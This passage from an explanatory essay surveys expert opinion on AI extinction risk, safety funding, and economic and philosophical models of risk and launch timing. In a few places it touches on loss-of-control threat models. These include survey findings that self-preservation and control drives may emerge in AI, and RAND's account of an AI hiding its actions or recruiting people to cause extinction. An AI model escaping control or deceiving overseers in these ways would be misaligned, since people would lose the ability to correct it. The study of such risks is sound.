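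The 3% depends partly on how the team defined the categories. They counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0%, along with "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding all of these to existential risk gives at most 12%, since one reply could fall into several categories. A researcher who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a plague would probably have been counted under malicious use, although mass death from a plague is also a severe risk. Opinions were also so scattered that barely one researcher in ten named even the most common worry.

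### How 5% and 3% can both be right

In a hypothetical group of 100 AI researchers, 40 put the probability that AI will cause human extinction at 1%, 20 at 5%, 30 at 10% and 10 at 50%. The median is 5%, the mean is 9.4%, and 40 people say 10% or more. These figures are close to what Grace and colleagues found with their question about long-run results, where the median was 5%, the mean was 9%, and 38% of people said 10% or more.

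If the same 100 people are then asked what worries them most, three of the ten who said 50% name extinction, and the other 97 people name something else. One of the 97 gives extinction a 10% chance, but late in the century. She writes "fraud" because she is almost certain that criminals will use AI to rob people next year. Another thinks extinction is possible but has no idea what to do about it, so he writes "bias", which he works on. Nobody has changed their mind between the two questions, yet the group's median estimate for extinction is 5% and the share who name it as their top worry is 3%.

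O'Donovan and colleagues' result is weak evidence that researchers dismiss extinction. Respondents were asked only for their greatest worry, so the answers can't show how many take extinction seriously as a lesser one. The share naming extinction would still be 3% if everyone else had put the risk at zero.

But it is a reason to wonder how firmly researchers believe their own probabilities. There are about eight billion people, so a 5% chance of everyone dying amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and a 1% chance amounts to 80 million. Anyone who ranked worries by expected deaths would put extinction first at either probability. Probably some of the 97 rank their worries another way, perhaps by how near or how certain the harms are, and others wrote down a number without thinking through what it implied.

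In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits equal or outweigh its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. This fits well with the 2023 survey, in which 68% were optimists. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a study of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, who put 41% of them in a group that sees both high risks and high benefits.

### How much do the surveys' flaws matter?

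Thomas Dietterich, who sat on the AAAI's panel in 2009 and later became the association's president, declined an invitation to take the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that with this assumption built in, almost any result could support an alarming conclusion.

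Dietterich was right about the question on long-run results, but the three questions about extinction and disempowerment contain no such assumption, and their medians were at least as high. Someone who thinks such machines are impossible could have answered 0% to those questions. He also complained that the survey was about how much to worry, when the field needs careful analysis of each risk. That objection is harder to answer, because respondents didn't have to give reasons for their numbers.

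Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. One of the three versions did name a mechanism, the loss of human control. People who received that version gave a median probability of 10%, while those asked about extinction through AI in general gave 5%, even though the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one. Naming a mechanism apparently made the outcome easier to imagine.

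The wording of other questions had an even larger effect. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The two events are almost the same, but respondents gave the first a 50% chance of happening by 2047 and the second by 2116. Answers this sensitive to wording are imprecise, so 5% is best read as "unlikely, but far from negligible".

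#### Who answered

Critics of the survey most often suspect that worried people were more likely to fill it in. AI Impacts, which ran it, has received money from funders concerned about existential risk, and Grace thinks AI safety specialists were probably more likely to respond. But the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit because of the questions on extinction. Only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

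Respondents who had thought little or very little about those impacts also gave a median of 5%. They are unlikely to have taken part to promote a cause, so their answers are the best evidence against bias. But they also make the 5% less impressive, because anyone who chose the lowest option on the scale, which came with the example "I can't remember thinking about this", was giving a first reaction. Respondents who had thought more about the subject gave somewhat higher probabilities.

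Other biases remain. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia also responded less often but gave higher probabilities of disaster, so the two gaps bias the survey's estimates of disaster in opposite directions. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the team had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. That omission matters in a survey about AI's effects on humanity. She also suspected that junior people were more likely to reply, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the answers on extremely bad outcomes.

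On the broadest of the three extinction questions, 47% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If the same share of all respondents held that view, that would be about 1,300 people. Even if each of the roughly 17,000 people who did not reply would have put the risk at zero, those 1,300 would be around 7% of everyone invited, so more than a handful of AI researchers see a serious danger.

#### What number they had in mind

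Anchoring is people's tendency to shift their answers towards a number they saw earlier. Grace and colleagues describe an extreme case from a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others. Some college graduates first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then estimated AI's risk in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages without seeing examples.

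If AI researchers were that easily swayed, the 5% would mean almost nothing. AI Impacts replies that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is persuasive, but it doesn't show what the same researchers would have said after reading about lightning.

Karger's team also ran a forecasting tournament in 2022. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. Among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, the median was 0.38%.

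### How much do researchers know about the arguments?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find the reasons behind these numbers, which had been given without explanation. He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Most of those he invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also invited doctoral students, some professional contacts and members of an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge.

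Field found two clusters of opinion. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the second see future AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

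| Statement | Agree |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% |

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The percentages for the first and third statements add up to 120, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that the dangers were exaggerated and that their colleagues should be concerned about them. These views are compatible, but headlines that divide researchers into believers and sceptics leave out people who hold both.

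Many respondents knew little about the arguments. Of Field's respondents, 63% either had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is one of the two claims on which Bostrom's case rests. (Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, which does not match his table.) A third were equally unfamiliar with the AI alignment problem (how to prevent misalignment).

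The least concerned people knew the least about these ideas. Field suggests that better explanation would help, but his data can't show this, because people who are already worried have a reason to read about safety, and concern may cause familiarity just as easily. Field also recruited most of his safety researchers from a single fellowship, and a few people who are both very worried and very well read can strengthen a correlation in a sample of 111. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning concepts.

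A researcher can also know the arguments and reject them because of beliefs about the technology. For a 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research, the AAAI surveyed 475 people, and O'Donovan and colleagues summarise the answers. 76% said scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly. The AAAI did not ask for a probability of extinction, so its survey can't settle the dispute between the larger surveys. But it helps explain why so many researchers feel no urgency, because someone who expects today's methods to stall has less reason to fear where they lead. The answers predate the rapid advances of 2026.

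### What specialists in AI risk think

People who work on these risks full-time give much higher estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers, which ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%.

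These people chose their careers because they think the risk is high, so their median is weak evidence of what AI experts in general think. Others in the field complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they agreed with one school of thought. The question also didn't mention AI. One respondent thought full extinction was fairly hard to bring about, and attributed most of their estimate to the indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

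Self-selection can push estimates even higher. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees of a public Harvard event on the subject gave an average estimate of 50.5% before it started. They answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey, in which researchers averaged 16.2%.

Respondents' other answers at the summit are more informative, because they show specialists disagreeing about what to do. Nearly three-quarters wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of takeover by misaligned AI, though those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more. Asked to pick up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical safety research, which came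 tenth of 14, well behind advocacy and policy.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a larger group of 272 experts, who completed three rounds of a Delphi study in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously and can revise their answers after seeing what the others said. The experts judged that if AI development continued as usual, 18 of 24 types of risk would each have a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. With practical safeguards, they judged that the number would fall to five.

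"Catastrophic" here means something much milder than extinction, so these figures are less alarming than they sound next to a 5% chance of extinction. More than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion would qualify, so a bad enough cyberattack might pass the threshold without killing anyone. According to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers also warn that the categories overlap and that nobody should add the probabilities together.

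### Opinion in 2026

All of the large surveys of researchers date from 2024 or earlier. Grace ran another one in 2024, and AI Impacts said in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but it has apparently not published them. The best recent evidence comes from a standing panel of experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make accurate forecasts. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the experts as leading AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, which makes them a broader group than AI researchers.

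In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It asked for separate answers for a world where AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030 and one where AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's answers.

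| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, so this is a severe risk, though not necessarily an existential one. Two experts may agree about how dangerous very capable AI would be and still give very different overall probabilities, because one of them doubts that such AI is coming soon. Dividing the question by speed of progress can show where they agree. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk of a catastrophe on this scale to AI.

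Even so, 57.5% of the experts had told the institute that they expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive.

Cybernews, an online publication, polled researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), about 39% of respondents wanted to slow the development of frontier AI and another 16% wanted a temporary halt. Nearly two-thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, took the result as a sign that unease had spread beyond safety campaigners, but the 2023 survey had already shown this.

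Only 103 people took part, and neither report gives a response rate. Even a random sample of that size could easily be wrong by ten percentage points, and this one may not have been random. The poll is more useful for showing how a question's format affects the answers. Given a short list of possible greatest risks over the next ten years, 20% of respondents picked misaligned AI. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to answer in their own words, 4% wrote about alignment and control. Some opinions may have changed in the two years between the surveys, but people also choose an answer more readily when it is offered to them.

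### Papers, people and money

Researchers who think a problem is serious don't necessarily work on it themselves. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. The team also asked about a problem that Stuart Russell has stressed, which is that a highly advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. More than half called this very important or among the most important problems in the field, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

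Published research fits this pattern. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, uses software to sort research papers by subject, and found that about 2% of AI papers in the years up to 2023 concerned safety. The number of safety papers had roughly quadrupled in five years, but AI research as a whole was growing quickly too. The Observatory's safety category includes work on making ordinary systems reliable or easier to interpret, so papers on extinction or loss of control make up less than 2%. But such counts miss work that the frontier labs keep private or publish only on their websites, and they are less reliable for papers in languages other than English.

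The best-known count of people working on AI safety is by Stephen McAleese, who in 2025 listed the organisations in the field and estimated the staff of each. His total was about 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 people in areas such as governance and advocacy, up from about 400 people altogether in 2022. O'Donovan and colleagues found 165,226 different authors of AI papers posted in just over four years, or roughly 275 for every full-time technical safety researcher. The ratio is crude, because many of those authors wrote a single paper or mainly work in another field. McAleese's method also tends to miss university researchers who work on safety part-time, and lab engineers whose jobs combine safety with making models more capable. His count is more than a year old, and the field was growing fast.

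Spending is the hardest to measure. Estimates put philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2024 at little more than $100 million, while Stanford University's AI Index put companies' total investment in AI that year at about $252 billion. That is about $1 for every $2,500, but the figures aren't directly comparable. The first leaves out safety spending by governments and the labs, which may well exceed what philanthropists spend. The second includes company takeovers and products that have nothing to do with frontier models. The labs' safety budgets are also difficult to define, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

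More money might not have solved the problem quickly. In papers for the February 2026 summit, safety leaders broadly agreed that the field needed talented people more than money.

These counts are a much better basis for complaint than the opinion surveys. Between a third and a half of researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing something as bad as extinction, and most wanted more work on safety, but very few were doing that work full-time. The counts don't show how many people would be enough. A small group can make great progress on a well-defined problem, as the biologists at Asilomar did, but they already knew how to contain their experiments, with air locks for example, while nobody yet knows how to guarantee control of a superintelligence.

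### The International AI Safety Report

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments commissioned a shared account of the evidence, which became the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026. A panel nominated by over 30 countries and by international bodies such as the United Nations and the European Union advised them, but the independent experts decided what to write. They review research and do not recommend policies.

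Where the writers disagree, they describe the competing views and say what evidence is missing, rather than voting or averaging their probabilities. The first edition, in January 2025, reported that some experts thought loss of control implausible, others thought it likely, and a third group thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. Unlike a survey, this doesn't show how many experts hold each view, but it does show what they disagree about, chiefly whether AI systems will become capable enough to escape control and whether they would then behave in ways that cause loss of control.

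The experts were clearer about present systems, finding that the AI of the time could not cause a loss of control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cited this finding in September, but it covers only the models available when the experts wrote, and such findings date quickly in this field. In October 2025 the team had already published an interim update, explaining that AI was "advancing far too fast for a single annual report". In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio raises a different worry, that the media and the public give too little attention to how companies might use AI to build monopolies, or how politicians might use it to tighten their hold on power.

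## Are the risks being weighed against the benefits?

The International AI Safety Report describes AI's dangers but leaves others to decide whether the benefits are worth them. A few economists and philosophers have tried. The best of these attempts use explicit models, so critics can change an assumption and see how the answer changes.

### How much risk is economic growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asked how long society should use an AI that would make everyone richer very quickly but might also kill everyone. The journal American Economic Review: Insights published the final version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024).

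In the model, each person's consumption starts at *c*₀ and grows at a rate *g*, so after *T* years it is *c*₀e^(*gT*). The AI also has a probability δ of causing extinction each year, so humanity's chance of surviving all *T* years is e^(−δ*T*). Utility, *u*(*c*), is the wellbeing that a person gets from consuming *c*, and death counts as zero. Society chooses *T* to make expected utility as large as possible:

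e^(−δ*T*) · *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*))

Strictly speaking, *T* measures how intensively society uses the AI. All the growth and danger come at once, and the survivors' consumption then stays constant forever.

One more year of AI brings a probability δ of losing everything, which costs δ*u*(*c*). It also raises consumption by a fraction *g*, which is worth *g* · *c* · *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the wellbeing that a little extra consumption adds. Society should stop when the cost catches up with the gain, which happens when

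*u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) · *c*) = *g*/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes around $40,000 a year. This value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and extra money benefits them less.

Jones takes *g* as 10%, five times the usual American growth rate, and δ as 1%. The right side is then 10, so society should use the AI until people are rich enough for the value of life to rise from 6 to 10. How rich they must be depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal.

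With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If today's consumption is 1, the value of life at consumption *c* is 6 + log *c*. It reaches 10 when people are e⁴, or about 55, times richer. That takes 40 years at 10% annual growth, and a 1% annual risk of extinction adds up to 33% over those 40 years.

With a "risk aversion" of 2, the benefit of extra consumption falls much faster as people get richer. Utility is 7 − 1/*c*, and the value of life is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer.

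| Risk aversion | Consumption multiplies by | Years of AI | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

The results differ so much because log utility has no upper limit, whereas 7 − 1/*c* can never exceed 7. Someone with today's average consumption already has a utility of 6, so even infinite wealth would make them only a sixth better off. Whether that is right depends on how much people who are already comfortable gain from getting richer, and no discovery about AI could settle that. Poorer people have more to gain, so in this model they should accept more risk than the rich.

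The results are just as sensitive to the danger. If δ is 2%, *g*/δ is 5. That is below the value of life today, so society should never start using the AI, even with log utility. Jones says that both values of δ are "completely made up".

### Longer lives

Jones also built a second model, in which society takes a single gamble on AI and needs to know the highest risk worth accepting.

| What AI delivers if all goes well | Highest acceptable risk, risk aversion 2 | Highest acceptable risk, risk aversion 3 |
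|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth a year and half the death rate | 29.0% | 26.5% |

In this model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. That matters far more than infinite wealth, because the benefit of extra years of life isn't capped the way the benefit of consumption is. Jones writes that a lower death rate and a risk of extinction are "in the same units".

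Caring more about future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because there is more to lose. If AI also lengthens lives, future people benefit too, and in one of Jones's cases the acceptable risk rises above 90%.

Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people disagree, and that their view would lower the acceptable risk. He also leaves out the option of waiting while safety research makes AI less dangerous. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's paper and explores that option. An error in Houlden's code at first hid some cases where pausing is best, and he published a correction in August 2025.

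### How much should society spend on safety?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) considers paying to reduce the danger instead of simply accepting or refusing it. Jones had thought the question too open-ended for standard economics until he saw Covid-19 as a guide. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, then removing a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. That amount, spread over two decades, could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, if the spending works. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

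Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), puts 1% of American GDP at about $290 billion a year. That is nearly 3,000 times what philanthropists spent on AI safety in 2024, though the labs and governments also fund it. Jones told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that he doesn't know the right amount but that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

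Jones's estimates depend heavily on what the money would achieve. Klement writes in *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, an investment newsletter, that one scenario calls for 8.3% of GDP if spending can halve the risk, but 5.9% if it can remove only a fifth. Including the lives of children and grandchildren raises the figure to 29.5%. In the comments on the "3 OOMs" post, a reader who had not read the paper asked how much risk each dollar would remove, and worried about what $100 billion a year would do in a field where people already accuse each other of making the danger worse. Jones includes effectiveness in his model, but he has to assume a value for it. His case for spending more is strong if the money helps at all, but it can't show that any particular programme would help.

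### Bostrom: the cost of waiting

In 2014 Bostrom was best known for warning about superintelligence, but his paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) argues that people alive today may have good reason to want it fairly soon. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that shared human aims might cure most diseases and even ageing. In reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the danger, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, not to Russian roulette.

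His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If everyone instead had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) · 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below 97%. Bostrom doesn't conclude that people should accept a 97% risk, only that their average remaining lifespan would be longer if they did. The figure also depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33%.

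People can also wait while researchers make AI safer, so Bostrom worked out the best delay for different starting risks and rates of safety progress.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

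If the risk is 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by about two percentage points. But in Bostrom's model 2.5% of people die during that year, and each would have had an 80% chance of surviving the launch and living for centuries, so waiting also lowers the average person's chance of such a long life by about two points. The gain and the loss are equal once the risk falls to about 19%, which is why the best delay is only eight months.

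The 2.5% is too high. Bostrom gets it by assuming that people with an average of 40 years left die at a constant rate of one in 40 each year, but most of them are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. At that rate, the same calculation says to wait until the risk is about 6%, which takes 11 years. (The wait would be slightly shorter in reality, because the people now alive will die at a faster rate as they age.)

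Bostrom's other refinements change the delay less. In the same example, discounting the future by 3% a year lengthens the delay from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best choice is to launch immediately. If each extra year of life is worth slightly less than the one before, the delay goes back up to 1.1 years.

He then separates the time it takes to build an extremely capable system from any pause before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly and use it in their work. In one scenario, they cut the risk by 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the year after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years. He summarises the approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and suggests basing the length of the pause on the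 results of safety tests.

This argument for pausing late rather than early depends on developers being able to contain a dangerous system while they study it, and being willing to wait. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is at most a few months ahead of its rivals. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as moving the work to military projects or less careful countries, and says that his models don't support any particular policy on their own.

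Even people who accept the model would want different launch dates. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so an early launch suits them better than it suits the young and comfortable. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore makes the best delay shorter.

### Replies to Bostrom

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. This dismays the mathematician Olle Häggström, because Bostrom's earlier writing did much to persuade people that the far future matters. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström fears that policymakers will treat Bostrom's results as advice, while Bostrom can say that he only followed an assumption to its conclusion.

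A critic in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that the same reasoning would have told every earlier generation to risk extinction for a slim chance of immortality, so humanity would probably have died out long ago. Another participant defended the focus on living people, pointing to falling birth rates and weak climate policy as evidence that most people care little about distant descendants. The participant also cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked about human extinction in the plainest terms did not find it uniquely bad. The critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. This is a good answer, because people who save nothing for their great-grandchildren may still be horrified by the idea of human extinction.

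Bostrom replied that the interests of living people are one part of a fuller moral view and worth studying separately. That is reasonable, but it means his delays answer only part of the question.

Jan Kulveit objected that living people also want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom had partly anticipated this. He thinks people's wishes for their relatives roughly cancel out, since a grandmother might accept a later launch to protect her grandchildren, but they might want an earlier one to save her. He conceded that the wish for humanity to continue would need a separate analysis.

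Häggström also objects on grounds of consent. A heart patient decides whether to have surgery, but a company that launches a superintelligence makes the decision for everyone. Häggström thinks unanimous agreement is too much to ask, but wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent first. He suspects most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom told Kulveit that one can work out the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it. That is true, but comparing the launch to surgery makes it sound more acceptable than it is, because patients normally choose their own operations.

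#### The risk of standing still

Bostrom says that a world without superintelligence isn't safe either, because people keep dying and other new technologies might destroy humanity. Ordinary deaths are terrible for the people who die, but they don't threaten the species, because new people are born. So someone whose main concern is humanity's survival should compare the danger from AI only with other causes of extinction that AI might prevent.

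*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of launching AGI against the risk of waiting. In the model, people should wait as long as a year's delay improves the odds of a safe launch by more than the chance that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept an AI risk of a few percent, and noted that selfish people should accept even more risk.

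The table below assumes an initial risk of 20%, which safety research cuts by a tenth each year. The first row is Bostrom's result, and the others use the same method but change how much is lost by waiting. The 0.1% in the last row is hypothetical.

| What a year's delay costs | Yearly rate | Launch when AI risk falls to | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths at Bostrom's constant rate | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |
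| Deaths at the actual world rate | 0.8% | 6% | 11 years |
| Extinction from other causes | 0.1% | 1% | 29 years |

Two people could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still want launch dates decades apart, if one worries only about extinction and the other only about the deaths of living people. Bostrom acknowledges that in his 2003 work he found even very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they made extinction less likely.

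### Could AI kill everyone?

Jones and Bostrom assume that AI could cause human extinction. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines how it might do so. The report comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with a long history of work on nuclear strategy. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team started from the hypothesis that people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered for AI to wipe them all out, then looked for a scenario that would disprove it.

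The team considered nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate changes to the atmosphere. They judged that a nuclear war would leave survivors, even if an AI launched every existing weapon. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000, more than enough to rebuild the population. The team could not rule out a deadlier combination of pathogens, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had cut themselves off.

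They also could not rule out an AI making the planet too hot for people. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, but factories can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of these gases could leave nowhere habitable. The AI would have to get enormous quantities produced without anyone stopping it.

In each case, the AI would need to aim at extinction, control important physical systems, persuade people to help it or keep them from noticing, and be able to keep itself running after humans were gone. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* summarises the conclusion that AI could possibly cause extinction, but only with extreme difficulty, and that pandemics are a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change. Vermeer thought this possibility was a reason to improve safety measures but not to end AI research.

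The study gives no probability of extinction, and it covers only three routes. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI already in control of society would not need an exotic weapon, because it could order some people to kill others, as governments have done in many genocides, and take as long as it liked. The Observatory assumes the loss of control that RAND considered hard to bring about, but it is right that once humans have lost control, the difficulty of killing everyone quickly is little reassurance.

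Extinction is also a narrow criterion. A nuclear war that left a billion survivors would not meet it, though it would be among the worst disasters in history. The RAND team also did not weigh the danger against AI's possible benefits, so their study helps with only the risk side of the comparison.

### Resilience or prevention?

*AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet. The essay argues for restraint in policy because people adopt AI more slowly than its capabilities advance. Researchers may invent new methods quickly, but companies take time to turn them into products, and hospitals, banks and governments take longer to adopt them. In areas where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind the technology, giving people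 time to notice and correct problems.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, which means making society better at limiting damage and recovering from it, whatever the cause. For example, defenders can use AI to find and fix weaknesses in software before criminals exploit them. They oppose drastic measures based on the assumption that superintelligence will be hard to control. If AI is a normal technology, they argue, such measures would make things much worse. For instance, keeping powerful models in a few hands concentrates power and lets a single failure do more harm. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan says that preparations for catastrophic risks still need work but are "on track".

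However, Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and do not try to estimate the probabilities of other outcomes. Someone could agree that AI will most likely be a normal technology and still think a 5% chance of extinction deserves drastic action.

One contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* objects that resilience is meaningless if humanity goes extinct. This is the hardest objection to answer, because people can learn from a cyberattack or a financial crash, but extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. The contributor thinks extinction is more likely than not, but the objection also works for people who think it unlikely. It would fail only if the chance of extinction were negligible or if drastic measures made extinction more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor believe something close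 to the latter about some drastic measures.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, makes a different objection. AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but that doesn't show that they will stay gradual, or that AI will resemble earlier inventions. Slow adoption also offers little protection against attackers. A hospital may spend years testing an AI before letting it treat patients, but a criminal can use the same AI the day it comes out. Even so, oliviahelens thinks the essay's policies may be right, partly because the United States needs to keep up with its adversaries.

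### Inputs that nobody can measure

These authors pass the first test of serious debate. Jones, Bostrom, and Narayanan and Kapoor all accept that AI could do great harm and that holding it back would sacrifice some benefits, and each gives reasons for how they weigh the two. The critics respond to those reasons instead of only questioning motives. The RAND team's work is narrower, but it gives the others a firmer basis than intuition for judging how extinction could happen.

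Neither these analyses nor the surveys can establish how likely extinction is. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert's estimate was about eight times the median superforecaster's. In Jones's model, doubling δ, the extinction risk, is enough to cut the optimal period of AI use from 40 years to none. Nor does anyone know how much safer a year of research or another billion dollars would make AI. Researchers can count papers and test existing models, but they can't measure how much that work reduces the danger from a system that doesn't exist yet. Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years is also a guess about what such a system could do for human health.

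Better evidence may narrow those gaps, but it won't settle how much an unborn person should count, how much great wealth benefits people who are already comfortable, or who is entitled to risk everyone's lives. Jones and Bostrom can show how much the results depend on the first two questions. On the third, Jones's model assumes a single planner who chooses for everyone, and Bostrom sets the question aside.

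## What remedies have experts proposed, and how have they stood up to criticism?

Jones and Bostrom calculated how long it might be worth waiting for safer AI, but they did not work out how to get rival companies and countries to wait. The best-known early attempt to do this failed.

### The pause letter of March 2023

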